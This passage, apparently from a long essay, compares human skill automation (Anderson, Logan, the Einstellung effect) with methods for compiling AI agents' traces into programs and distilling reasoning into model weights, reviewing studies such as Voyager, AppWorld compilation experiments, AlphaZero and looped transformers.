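Anderson and Logan explain the speed-up differently. In Anderson's account, an early form of the rule merging in ACT-R, practice compiles a procedure into fewer, larger rules. Someone who starts with general rules for finding and pressing each digit of a phone number ends up with a single rule for dialling Mary's whole number. Anderson reports knowing some phone numbers only by dialling them.

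In Logan's account, the procedure never changes. Each time a person deals with an item, memory stores that encounter separately, along with the answer. When the item comes up again, all the stored memories race against one another and against the procedure, and the person can use whichever answer arrives first. More practice adds more memories to the race, so the quickest one tends to arrive sooner. Suppose retrieving a memory takes between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds, with every time in that range equally likely. On average, a single memory takes 0.9 seconds, the quickest of four takes 0.6, and the quickest of nine takes 0.5, although no individual memory has become faster.

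Memory can produce an answer before the procedure does, even when each memory is slower on average. In one set of Logan's computer simulations, the procedure averaged 350 to 450 milliseconds and each memory averaged 500. After an item had appeared sixteen times, memory produced the answer first in 68 per cent of cases.

The accounts predict different results for new items. If practice improves the procedure itself, people should also be faster on items they haven't practiced. Anderson's theory predicts this for merged rules that are still general, but not for rules that contain particular facts, such as the one for Mary's number. If practice only adds memories, people should handle a new item much as a beginner would.

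Logan and a colleague tested this in a thirteenth session, in which people checked equations made from letters they had not practised. At the start of training, people counted through the alphabet, and each extra letter added 400 to 500 milliseconds. By the twelfth session, the size of the number in the equation made almost no difference to their response time. With the new letters, each step again added about 400 milliseconds, so twelve sessions of practice had done very little to speed up the counting itself. In other experiments, people decided whether strings of letters were real words. They became faster on repeated strings, including made-up ones, than on new strings.

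Speelman and Shadbolt (2018) describe a similar change in an experiment where people practised saying how many dots were in a picture. They had to count at first, but after enough practice they could answer from memory.

These results favour Logan's account for tasks with a small set of recurring items. They are weaker evidence about skills such as driving, where no two situations are exactly alike, and Logan accepts that people may develop general procedures in other kinds of task. The practice curves also partly support Anderson. In the simplest version of the merging process, the number of steps halves with every repetition, so it declines exponentially. Logan's race predicts a power curve, so the findings on individual learners count against its strict form.

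The two theories have since moved closer together. The current version of ACT-R always builds particular facts into its new rules, so those rules are often as narrow as the memories in Logan's theory. Some of what people call skill is a large collection of cached answers, so human practice is not straightforward evidence for compiling general procedures in machines.

### Muscle memory, reflexes and habits

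The nervous system, mainly the brain, stores what people call muscle memory. Signing a cheque uses the fingers and wrist, while signing in large letters on a blackboard mostly uses the elbow and shoulder, yet the two signatures look alike. The learned skill must therefore be more general than a pattern of use in particular muscles. *Motor control for instance* extends Logan's theory to such movements and argues that people control even reaching and standing by drawing on stored instances.

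A practised movement differs from a spinal reflex in that the person can usually still decide whether to begin it. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the thigh muscle stretches, and a nerve carries the signal to the spinal cord. There it passes directly to the nerve that makes the same muscle contract, and the leg kicks without input from the brain.

Skill and habit are hard to tell apart because practice produces both. Skill is the ability to do something well, and habit is the tendency to give a familiar response even when it no longer suits the goal. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) extends the theories of Fitts and Anderson to the control of one's own thoughts, and distinguishes skills from rigid habits by their flexibility. Skill and habit lead to the same action while the task stays the same, so an experimenter has to change the task to separate them.

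In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019), Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise for four days which key to press for each of several symbols, then changed some of the pairings. People learned the new pairings easily and made few mistakes when they had time. When they had to respond within about 300 to 600 milliseconds of seeing the symbol, they often pressed the old key. If they had practised longer before the change, the old response was ready even sooner. Hardwick and colleagues concluded that a habit prepares a response without necessarily carrying it out, and that deliberate control can replace that response if there is time, which means a strong habit can go unnoticed until a person has to hurry.

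### Slips and the water jars

Automatic routines also cause mistakes in everyday life. Logan gives the example of driving a visitor to dinner while deep in conversation, and arriving at the office. The driving itself may be perfect, but the familiar junctions trigger the usual turns, and the driver isn't paying enough attention to notice that the destination is different.

Compiling can also remove a useful check. Anderson imagines a person following instructions that include pulling a lever. A beginner can stop to consider whether pulling it would do harm in the present situation, but that chance may be gone once the steps have merged into one sequence. Anderson mentions a popular belief among pilots and others that people of intermediate skill make the most errors. If that is right, the reason may be that they have begun to act without checking and have not yet learned which checks they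 still need.

A routine can cause trouble even when it gives the right answer. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure amounts of water with three jars. In one problem, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour out enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Several more problems have the same solution, B − A − 2C. The next problem has jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18. The formula still works, but adding A and C is much simpler.

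According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), people who had succeeded with the formula tended to keep using it and missed the short solution. When Luchins told them "Don't be blind", more than half found it. Another problem has jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The formula gives 42, while A − C gives the right answer. Some people who had learned the formula could not solve this problem, although beginners find it easy.

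Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set. Luchins thought that extra practice with the formula made no difference, but Crooks and McNeil found in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* that more practice led to worse performance later. In *Why do people fail to see simple solutions?*, Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić (2020) found that the effect was just as large in people asked to think aloud while they worked, so putting reasoning into words is not enough to prevent it.

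In Anderson's explanation, a series of steps that keeps succeeding merges into one strong rule, which is then chosen over a simpler alternative. He considers this a good strategy most of the time, since a method that has just worked will probably work again. He also notes that the Einstellung effect can appear after about six problems, while automatic detection takes hundreds of trials, so people can become attached to a method long before it becomes automatic. With the 15, 39 and 3 jars, checking the answer would not reveal that a simpler method exists, because the long method also gives the correct amount. The person would have to look for a better method, and the routine makes that search unnecessary.

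### How far the comparison with machines goes

The results that depend on the structure of the task apply most directly to machines. A routine in a brain or a computer needs situations that consistently require the same response. If the correct response changes, the old routine will produce errors until something stops or replaces it. A system that has stored answers to old cases may be no better than a beginner on new ones.

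The reasons for automating a procedure differ between people and language models. Human neurons are slow, and people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Anderson attributes many of his geometry students' errors and much of their slowness to limited working memory, which made them lose intermediate results and have to work them out again. Compiling helps because a person no longer has to hold the rule in mind while using it. A language model can have the whole rule in its input and use it for every token it writes. This takes time and computing power, but the model does not have to rehearse the rule to avoid forgetting it.

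Automating a task also frees a person's attention for something else, such as talking while driving. A company that wants an agent to do two things at once can run a second copy of the model. It can also buy faster hardware or leave a rare task uncompiled, so its decision to automate depends largely on cost. People have far less choice, because they cannot speed up their neurons or add a second stream of attention.

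Replacing a routine can also be much easier for a machine than for a person. Shiffrin and Schneider's most practised searchers could not get rid of their old responses even though they knew the task had changed, whereas a programmer can delete a stored program in a moment and restore it later. A routine that training has spread through a network's weights is more like a human habit, because it is harder to remove without affecting other abilities.

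People also compile procedures slowly, and Anderson argues that this protects them. They cannot tell which parts of an instruction will matter until they have tried to use it, and compiling slowly gives them time to notice that a necessary check has disappeared. An agent that learns from its own traces has the same problem, because a trace, unlike a program, does not show which details matter. If the agent compiles a routine after a single successful run, it loses the protection of learning slowly.

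## Turning an agent's past runs into program code

Many engineers want a model to work out a procedure once and save it as program code that can repeat it. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that handles faults in a large cloud network, and argues that an agent's exploration should be "a discovery mechanism, not a permanent execution model". If an agent solves a new kind of fault and the system saves nothing, the next fault of that kind takes just as much work to investigate, and the agent may find a worse solution. A program does the same thing every time and uses tokens only where it calls a model.

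*Build System 1 Companies*, a short forum post, applies the argument to the whole economy. It predicts that AI will at first supply mostly slow work, or "system 2" in Kahneman's terms. It recommends using that work to make fast "system 1" tools, such as reusable software libraries and specialised factory robots, which it calls the economy's "muscle memory". The post has no measurements, but several teams have since tested how well agents' runs can be turned into code.

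### Voyager kept the model in the loop

An influential early attempt took place in the game Minecraft, where players gather materials and make better and better tools. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 propose a task, such as making a stone shovel, and write a JavaScript program to do it. After the program ran in the game, GPT-4 revised it using any error messages and a report of what had happened, such as being two planks short. A separate copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was, Voyager stored the program in a library. If the task was still incomplete after four rounds of writing, Voyager moved on to another one.

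For each new task, Voyager searched the library for the five programs with the best-matching descriptions and put them in GPT-4's prompt, so that GPT-4 could use them in a new program. Wang and colleagues tested this on four unfamiliar tasks in a new world. With the library, Voyager succeeded in all three attempts at each task and needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average, compared with 26 to 36 rounds and one failed attempt without it. The library made little difference to how quickly Voyager made simple tools, and stone tools took slightly longer with it. This fits the idea that stored skills help most when a task is made up of other tasks.

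GPT-4 still had to write a program for every task, though the library shortened its work. This suited Minecraft, where Voyager kept looking for new things to do. An office that makes the same request every week could rerun last week's program without having a model write a new one.

But a program that runs without a model has to do more than a Voyager skill does. In Voyager, GPT-4 could read a request, choose the right values to pass to a skill and write code to work around the skill's faults. A program running alone must find its own inputs, handle variations and detect when something has gone wrong. Later systems therefore put much more effort into working out which parts of a run will apply to the next one.

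### From traces to a program

The process starts with successful traces of the same kind of task. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) groups traces automatically by how similar their requests and actions are. It favors groups that are too small over groups that are too large, because splitting one task into two groups still gives two working programs, while combining two tasks gives a program that mixes them up.

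The compiler then removes actions that did not contribute to the result. El Yadouni and Li examined 56 recurring tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. In the median task, 51 per cent of the agent's calls either looked up documentation or exactly repeated an earlier call. Repeating a call with different details is sometimes necessary. An agent that searches for seven different songs needs all seven searches. If it retries one search with small corrections until it works, the program needs only the last try. If it asks for pages 0, 1 and 2 of a list, the program needs a loop. The compiler can distinguish these cases by comparing the details of the calls.

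Next, the compiler works out where each value came from. In a request for money through the payment app Venmo, the amount comes from the user, while the access token that proves the user has logged in comes from an earlier call. TraceCompiler sorts values into constants, user inputs, copies of earlier results, values calculated from them, and choices that still need a model. Mistakes here can break the program later. For example, an access token looks like a constant because it stays the same throughout a run, but a program that stored it would stop working once the token expired.

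El Yadouni and Li count one call as dependent on another only if it uses a value that nothing else could have supplied. They tested a simplified version of this rule on 15,775 known dependencies in artificial conversations about travel. About 93 per cent of the dependencies it reported were real, and it found 94 per cent of the known dependencies. Assuming that each call depended on the previous one was right only 58 per cent of the time. But most of the simplified rule's accuracy came from attributing each value to the most recent call that could have produced it. Accuracy fell to 40 per cent when they picked at random among the possible calls. The test therefore supports tracing values through a run, but it is weak evidence for the stricter requirement to rule out every other source.

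A model can now write the program, with parameters in place of the recorded values. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from simulated housework. In one trace, an agent looks in two drawers, on a desk and on a bed before picking up a book. In another, it tries two shelves and two drawers before picking up a mug. Both traces become the same loop: go to the next place, open it if it opens, look for the object, and take the object once it appears. The program can search for other objects in other rooms.

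Some steps still need judgement. *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an analyst who updates a workbook of rental listings every Monday and flags likely scams. A model might have to work out that "L.A." means the Los Angeles sheet, judge whether each listing is a scam, and write a summary of the changes. The compiled program calls a model at a fixed point for each of these steps, and the model must return a particular type of answer, such as yes or no.

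Sabouri and colleagues then try to eliminate most of the model calls. The program can store which sheet "L.A." refers to and call a model only for names it hasn't stored. It can combine several questions in one call. It can also replace a model's judgement with a rule, such as flagging any listing that asks for a Venmo payment before a viewing. Such a rule costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same answer for the same listing, but it would miss a scammer who asked for gift cards.

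Finally, the program has to work on cases that weren't used to write it. Guo and colleagues try each new function on held-out tasks, have the model rewrite any that fail, and discard those that keep failing. *PreAct* resets the app, runs the new program from the beginning, and stores it only if a separate check confirms that the task is done. The separate check matters because a program can complete every step without doing the task. One program for adding a contact filled in the form, pressed "Save" and reported success, but the phone had no new contact.

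### Three kinds of step

García-Carrasco and colleagues, whose alarm program appeared earlier, took three kinds of task through this whole process and counted the cost of compiling as well as the cost of running. Each of their programs is a graph in which every step names what may follow it. There are three types of step, defined by the answers they can give:

- EXECUTE runs ordinary code, for example to fetch the alarms or calculate a new time.
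- DECIDE asks a model one question with a limited set of answers, such as whether the alarm should ring earlier or later.
- GENERATE asks a model for an answer that nobody can list in advance, such as an explanation to the user.

If a DECIDE step returns an answer that is not on its list, the program stops with an error. Code can check only the form of a GENERATE step's answer, so the program never uses that free text to choose its next step. Before running the graph, a reader can also see where it may call a model.

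A language-model agent compiled the traces into a program. It received the traces, the rules for writing a graph, a short document about how the finished program would run, and a simulated world containing only the traced cases, but no description of the task. It wrote a program, ran it, compared the resulting changes with those in the traces, and repaired the program until they matched. This took three to five minutes for each kind of task.

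The traces lacked some information the compiler needed. Three attempts with the same traces produced programs that took three different sets of inputs. All three were reasonable, because a trace does not show which values the program will receive and which it must look up. Another program made every change correctly but never signaled that it had finished, so the task remained incomplete. The team specified the inputs and the completion signal in the written instructions. A company compiling its own agents' runs would also have to specify how its other software will call the program.

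### Thirty held-out cases

García-Carrasco and colleagues used three families of AppWorld tasks. In the first, the agent must follow every artist in a genre who has at least a given number of followers. In the second, it must move an alarm and switch off the rest. In the third, it must remove songs released before or after a given year from a music library and its playlists. The team collected 46 traces from an agent running on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and kept ten further cases from each family for testing.

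| | Artists | Alarms | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases solved by the agent | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cases solved by the program | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agent's model calls per run | 9.3 | 7.7 | 13.3 |
| Program's model calls per run | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent's median time | 46 s | 38 s | 62 s |
| Program's median time | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Agent's cost per 1,000 runs | $2.25 | $1.57 | $4.11 |
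| Program's cost per 1,000 runs | $0.02 | $0.03 | $0 |
| Runs needed to break even | 50 | 41 | 31 |

The programs solved all 30 cases and the agent solved 29. In its one failure, the agent changed the right alarms but returned a time where the test expected no answer. The median program run cost 98 times less than the median agent run and was about 76 times faster.

The number of model calls depended on how the request identified the items to act on, and longer programs did not necessarily need more calls. Code can find the year and the word "before" in a request to remove songs released before 2021. A request to follow classical artists is harder because "classical" has to match one of the genre labels in the app's data, so the program looks up the available genres and has a model choose one. The song program needed no model calls and was the shortest of the three.

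Collecting and compiling the traces cost between 6 and 13 cents per family. At the amount saved on each run, it takes 31 to 50 runs to recover that cost. That is a small number for a company that handles thousands of similar requests, but a large one for a person setting alarms. The study had only 24 to 27 different cases in each family, so a user who made each request once would have paid less by using the agent for all of them.

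### Where the saving came from

García-Carrasco and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, since the agent's traces already show how to do the task. For each new request, they gave a model all of the family's traces and the request in one prompt, then ran the code it wrote. This also solved all 30 cases, so the traces contained enough information to do the work. It took about 16 seconds per case, compared with 46 for the agent.

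Storing experience as text worked, but running the model this way cost $8.06 per 1,000 runs, about three times as much as the agent and 425 times as much as the compiled programs. The model read about 115,000 tokens of traces and instructions for every case, compared with 90,000 for the agent over a whole run and 452 for the compiled programs. Most of the 115,000 tokens were cached and billed at a discount, and without the cache the cost would have been nearly five times higher.

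In another test, the team kept the compiled programs but used DeepSeek to answer their DECIDE questions instead of the usual specialised model, which only chooses between set answers. This made the programs about seven times more expensive, but they still solved every case and cost about twenty times less than the agent. Most of the saving therefore came from replacing the agent's loop with code rather than from using the cheaper decision model.

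The researchers also compiled each family twice more from the same traces, bringing the total to nine programs. These had between 13 and 20 steps, and some called a model for work that others did in code, but each program solved all ten of its held-out cases. The original three therefore probably did not succeed by luck. The researchers did not compare the programs with a script written by a person, so the experiment shows only that compiling is cheaper than running an agent each time. For tasks this regular, ordinary programming might have worked just as well.

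### What the thirty cases leave open

Thirty successes out of thirty are consistent with a true success rate as low as 90 per cent, and ten out of ten for a single family are consistent with a rate as low as 74 per cent. García-Carrasco and colleagues therefore claim that the programs achieve similar success to the agent at much lower cost, but not that they are more reliable. The differences in cost and time are so large that a bigger sample is unlikely to reverse them for these tasks.

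It is less clear how far the result extends to other tasks. The team chose task families that take several steps, change something in the apps and differ in how much of the request a program can interpret. AppWorld generates each family from a template, so its cases are more uniform than real requests. Every held-out request used wording that also appeared in at least one trace, and only the users, their data and the dates were new. The experiment does not show how the programs would handle a request like "give me another half hour in bed, but leave the gym alarm on". Programs compiled from a single trace of the alarm or song tasks failed on most held-out cases, partly because they relied on the wording in that trace.

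The test also matched each request with the right program in advance. In everyday use, a system would have to recognise which requests belong to a compiled family and send the rest to the agent. García-Carrasco and colleagues leave this step to future work. If the system misclassified a request, the wrong program could run without any error to reveal the mistake.

### Four other approaches

Other teams have made different choices about what to produce and when to refuse:

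| System | What it produces | What the researchers measured | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashScript, by Sabouri and colleagues | A Python program with model calls at fixed points | Accuracy, consistency, tokens and time on 120 data-analysis tasks | Nothing, as it has no refusal step |
| TraceCompiler, by El Yadouni and Li | A workflow that leaves unclear choices to a model | Calls saved and success on one kind of payment request | Tasks where the traces leave an irreversible action unclear |
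| Skill-DisCo, by Guo and colleagues | Python functions that an agent can call | Success, number of turns and cost in simulated housework and on websites | Functions that fail on held-out tasks |
| The system in *PreAct* | A sequence of screen checks and actions, with branches | Success and speed on a phone, a desktop and a website | Programs that fail when run again from a clean start |

The FlashScript tests compared compiled programs with an agent that followed a skill file. A typical task was to compare the number of users on two dates and draw a chart if it had fallen by more than 10 per cent. The programs were right on every run, and the agent was right on 97 per cent. The agent also read about 70 times as many tokens and took 4.4 seconds, compared with 1.5 for the programs. When the researchers combined several requests in one prompt, the programs still made no mistakes, but the agent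 was right in about 23 per cent of runs, apparently because it mixed up the instructions. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and some of its mistakes were addition errors. A stronger model would probably have made fewer mistakes, so the gap in accuracy may be smaller for the best current agents.

Sabouri and colleagues also tested how much the runs contributed to the programs. They wrote some programs from a run alone, some from a template showing which parts of the request could change, and some from both. Programs written from a run alone solved the original case but failed on some new ones, while those written from the template alone solved all the new cases. The programs therefore generalised mostly because someone had stated in advance what would vary. García-Carrasco and colleagues gave their compiler no template, but it could compare many traces to identify what changed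 between them.

If a template is enough, a company may not need an agent to discover the procedure. *Compiled AI* generates a workflow's code directly, which takes about 9,600 tokens, and after about 17 transactions this uses fewer tokens in total than calling a model each time. Traces are more useful when nobody can describe the procedure beforehand, or when the description doesn't match how the work is done.

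A trace can also contain an error that doesn't affect the result of that run. In one FlashScript task, the request concerned percentage growth, but the agent compared totals. Both methods gave the same answer, so the run passed. The skill file written from the run contained the same error, and an agent using it was right only 67 per cent of the time on that kind of task, compared with 87 per cent without it. The model that wrote the compiled program found the error while planning and corrected it.

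TraceCompiler is more cautious about what it compiles. The workflow mentioned earlier, which cut 34 calls to 11, came from three runs that requested money on Venmo. El Yadouni and Li then tested each case using only information from the other two runs. The workflow passed 15 of 21 checks, including every check in two of the cases. In the third, the recipient was not among the user's Venmo friends, and neither of the other runs had looked in the phone's contacts. The workflow stopped without requesting any money, which is a sensible way to fail. But the researchers had translated the workflow into code by hand and written the rules for reading the request themselves, so the score does not measure the compiler alone.

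In the task the compiler refused, an agent changed a playlist using songs from a to-do list. The logs recorded adding and removing a song as the same action, so the compiler could not determine which the user wanted and produced no program. This is a good reason to refuse, but El Yadouni and Li do not report how many of the 56 recurring tasks their compiler would refuse. A compiler that refused most tasks would be safe but not very useful. The researchers also did not measure the resources compiling requires.

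Skill-DisCo leaves the agent in charge, as Voyager did, and this limits the savings. With GPT-4o and five stored functions, success at simulated housework rose from 96.3 to 99.3 per cent, but the cost per task fell by only 2 per cent. On websites, success rose from 23.9 to 29.1 per cent and the cost rose by about 5 per cent. The functions saved some turns, but the agent had to read their descriptions on every turn. Functions made by GPT-4o helped a weaker model, the small open Qwen3.5-9B, much more. Its success at the housework rose from 54.5 to 98.5 per cent, and its running cost fell by 41 per cent.

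Guo and colleagues found that merging similar traces mattered more than writing code. Making functions from each trace separately produced 43 overlapping functions and a success rate of 53 per cent. When they merged the traces but described the procedures in plain language, the agent succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Writing the merged procedures as code raised that to 99.3 per cent and more than halved the number of tokens the agent read.

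*PreAct* reports that its programs replay tasks on a shopping website 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent, without calling the model at each step. Most of the tasks did not get any faster, however, because the system checks programs before storing them and rejected about 83 per cent. With this check, the system solved on average 1.2 more tasks the second time round in a set of 15 phone tasks. Without it, the system solved 1.4 fewer, because unchecked programs had made it worse at tasks it had already done.

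Compiling and checking a program took 162 per cent as long as the original run on the phone and 217 per cent as long on the desktop. According to the paper, the first repeat makes up for this time, but a replay cannot save more than one full run, so it would take at least two repeats on the phone and three on the desktop. The check also carries out the task again, which is harmless in a simulation that can be reset but in real use might send an email or make a payment twice. The stored programs also did not help with unfamiliar tasks. On 30 new desktop tasks, the system averaged 56 per cent with its library, compared with 67 per cent in a single trial without it.

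### Code in daily use

Malik's system handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month, and much of this work is repetitive. An agent investigates each new type of incident, and a person must approve any changes it proposes. Once ten runs have succeeded and 90 per cent of runs have followed the same sequence of actions, the system can turn the procedure into a program that uses a model only to interpret information. After 50 successful runs of that program, it can replace the remaining model calls with code, which a person must review.

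Over eight months, the share of incidents that code handled without a model rose from zero to about 45 per cent. By the end, programs with some model calls handled another 30 per cent, and the agent handled the remaining quarter or so. The cost per incident fell by more than 70 per cent while the number of incidents roughly doubled. Malik did not compare the system with a similar one that had no compiling, so cheaper or better models may account for some of the saving. Malik expects less benefit where most problems are new.

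## Training a network to answer without the intermediate steps

A program suits a procedure that someone can spell out, but much practised human skill is hard to put into words. An experienced doctor, for example, may recognise a rash at a glance and struggle to explain how. Some researchers therefore think a routine naturally belongs in the network's own weights, where it would work like a person's intuition. After reasoning through enough similar problems, the model would give the answer straight away.

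Language models can already solve some puzzles without writing out the intermediate steps. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the model has to work out how long it took to fill half the cave. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right one is 59. GPT-4 solved 95 per cent of 150 such puzzles, usually by writing out its reasoning. When asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, it still solved 88 per cent, which the researchers attribute to well-developed intuition. Such intuition can be very narrow, though. GPT-3, an older model, solved 12 per cent of the doubling puzzles unaided and 92 per cent with seven solved examples in its prompt, but it only had to subtract one from the number of days.

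In *Intelligence isn't about parameter count. It's about time*, Amazon scientist Soatto gives a theoretical reason for storing procedures in weights. A system can solve a new task by trying out programs, shortest first, until one works. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, so if earlier tasks have supplied pieces that shorten the missing program by ten bits, the search becomes about a thousand times shorter. Soatto argues that training a model to solve tasks quickly therefore makes it store reusable methods. This argument supports reducing reasoning but not eliminating it, and for tasks with checkable answers, Soatto recommends looking for the shortest chain of thought that gets the answer right.

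### Keeping the answer and dropping the reasoning

The simplest way to move reasoning into weights is a form of distillation in which a model learns from its own slower work. Suppose a company has thousands of alarm requests but no record of the right answers. The model reasons through each request eight times. If most of the attempts arrive at 6:30, the company keeps the request and that answer, and throws the reasoning away. If no answer wins a majority, it drops the request. It then fine-tunes the model on the pairs that remain, adjusting the weights to reduce this quantity:

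*L*(*w*) = −Σ log *p*_*w*(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is a request, *y* is the answer that passed the filter, and *w* is the model's weights. *p*_*w*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a model with those weights gives *y* immediately after reading *x*. The sum runs over all pairs that passed the filter, and *L* is the loss, which is high when the model assigns low probabilities to the right answers. With natural logarithms, a pair adds 2.3 to the loss if the model assigns *y* a probability of 10 per cent, but only 0.1 if it is 90 per cent.

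The formula doesn't include the reasoning. Training rewards the network for producing 6:30 but doesn't show it the step of subtracting thirty minutes from seven o'clock, so the network has to find its own way to compute the answer.

Keeping only the majority answer from the model's reasoned attempts can make the trained model more accurate than the reasoning it learned from. If 60 per cent of the attempts reach the right answer, training on all of them would teach the model to give that answer about 60 per cent of the time, while training on the majority answer teaches it to do so nearly every time. This filter fails when most attempts reach the same wrong answer, because the model then learns to give that answer automatically.

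### What game programs learned from search

Researchers trained game-playing networks to imitate a slower procedure before they did the same with language models. In 2017 Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber described expert iteration and tested it on the board game Hex. A tree search serves as the expert, slowly examining possible continuations, and a neural network learns to predict the moves the search chooses. The network then guides the next round of search, which makes the search stronger and gives the network better moves to learn from.

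DeepMind's AlphaZero, which appeared in the same year, used this loop to master chess, shogi and Go. For each position, its network gives every legal move a probability and estimates who will win. During training, these estimates guided a search of 800 simulations before each move, and the share of simulations that went to each move became the network's new target. Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 10 per cent, but the search finds that it wins and uses 70 per cent of the simulations on it. Training then moves the network's probability towards 70 per cent, so the search tries such sacrifices sooner in similar positions later. Booch and colleagues describe a similar process in people, whose intuition directs deliberate thought to the promising parts of a large problem.

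The network never made the search unnecessary. DeepMind measured the difference in playing strength in AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program for Go. The program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone. A lead of 400 Elo points means winning about ten games for every one lost, so the network alone would lose practically every game against the full program.

Later work narrowed the gap in chess. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess program that relies on search. Stockfish had spent 50 milliseconds on each of about 15 billion possible moves from ten million games, a total of about 24 years on one processor. To play, the network rated each legal move and chose the best without looking further ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games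 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs.

A network can therefore replace a great deal of search if someone produces the examples and the rules never change. Unlike a planner, though, the chess network could fail to finish a game it was winning. It often rated many moves as almost certain to win, and because it chose each move afresh, it could switch between them without making progress. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose the move in such cases.

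### Tasks that a model could and could not absorb

Language models are a harder test because their tasks vary much more than board games do. In 2024, Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta tried to distill four kinds of written reasoning into direct answers, using Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion weights.

One task was to join the last letters of the given words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". The model was right 30 per cent of the time when it answered directly. A slower method, in which it rephrased the question before answering, raised this to 44.5 per cent. After training on filtered answers from the slower method, the model was right 98 per cent of the time when it answered directly. Training on the unfiltered answers gave 87.5 per cent. Training on the majority of its own direct answers gave only 69.5 per cent, so part of the gain came from the slower method.

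In another task, the model read that a coin started heads up and that various people had or had not flipped it, and had to say whether it ended heads up. Before training, the model was right 56 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 77 per cent when it used the slower method. After training, its direct answers were right 76 per cent of the time. The model also learned to ignore misleading hints in questions, and did so about as well as when it first rewrote the question without them.

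Yu and colleagues also trained the model to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The slow method listed criteria, scored both answers on each one and combined the scores, which took five or six times as much computation as an ordinary verdict. They kept only cases where the verdict stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. The trained model gave its verdict in four tokens and agreed with human judges more often than the slow method. It also beat GPT-4 on the test most like its training data, but on a less similar test GPT-4 was better at judging answers about reasoning and coding.

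Yu and colleagues also trained a model on the majority answers to 7,461 school mathematics word problems, but it did poorly when it had to answer such problems directly. Only 57 per cent of the majority answers were correct, so the model learned from many wrong ones. Word problems may also be harder to answer directly because one calculation often needs the result of another. In contrast, a model can find the last letters of several words at the same time, and the final side of a coin depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

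Removing the reasoning all at once may also have been a mistake. In the same year, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber removed it gradually. They started with a model that wrote out every step, deleted the first few tokens of reasoning from the training examples, and trained the model until it had adapted. They repeated this until only the question and answer were left. Each stage required the model to do only a little more of the reasoning without writing it down. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with only twelve layers, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 per cent accuracy without writing any intermediate results. Ordinary training on answers alone failed beyond four digits. On school mathematics, a larger model trained with the gradual method answered just over half of the problems correctly, still fewer than with the reasoning written out.

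In 2025, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues examined the internal computations of a network trained this way and found that, for each digit of the answer, it retrieved products of digit pairs that it had computed earlier in the text. A network trained only on answers did not learn to do this, although it had enough layers. A network may therefore fail to learn a routine from finished answers even if it is capable of carrying it out.

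### Moving the steps out of words

Since then, much of the research has kept the intermediate steps but stopped writing them as words. In December 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta had a model take the vector (a long list of numbers) from the end of one forward pass as its next input. The vector can carry more information than a single word. GPT-2 solved 34 per cent of school mathematics problems this way, compared with 43 per cent using written reasoning and about 17 per cent answering directly. In 2025 Zhenyi Shen and colleagues matched the accuracy of written reasoning on a model of that size, with about a third as many steps. Such models still make several passes before they answer.

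Another approach adds computation inside each pass. A transformer sends its input through a stack of layers, or blocks, each with its own weights. A looped transformer, as Raschka explains in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, sends the result through the same stack again. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, runs its 22 blocks twice, which gives it the depth of 44 blocks with the memory needed for only 22 sets of weights. In a 2025 experiment that Raschka reviews, a looped model kept improving at mathematics and programming as its loops increased, but its score on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight. In another experiment, looping barely changed the number of facts a model could memorise but improved its multi-step mathematics. Looping therefore seems to help a model use what it has stored rather than increase how much it can store.

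These methods have not replaced written reasoning in the strongest models. A model from August 2026 that passed vectors from one token to the next wrote shorter reasoning on a set of mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but its reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions. GPT-6 Astra still writes a chain of thought. Raschka notes that it needs fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy, and attributes this mainly to a more capable model making fewer mistakes and backtracking less. Successive models thus do more of the computation in their weights even when nobody has tried to compile a particular task.

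### Small specialist models

A large model's answers can also train a much smaller network, such as one that only reads alarm requests. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised training the small network to copy the large one's probabilities and not just its top answer. If the large model gives a customer's message a 70 per cent chance of being about billing, 25 per cent about a refund and 5 per cent about a technical fault, the small network also learns that billing and refund messages resemble each other.

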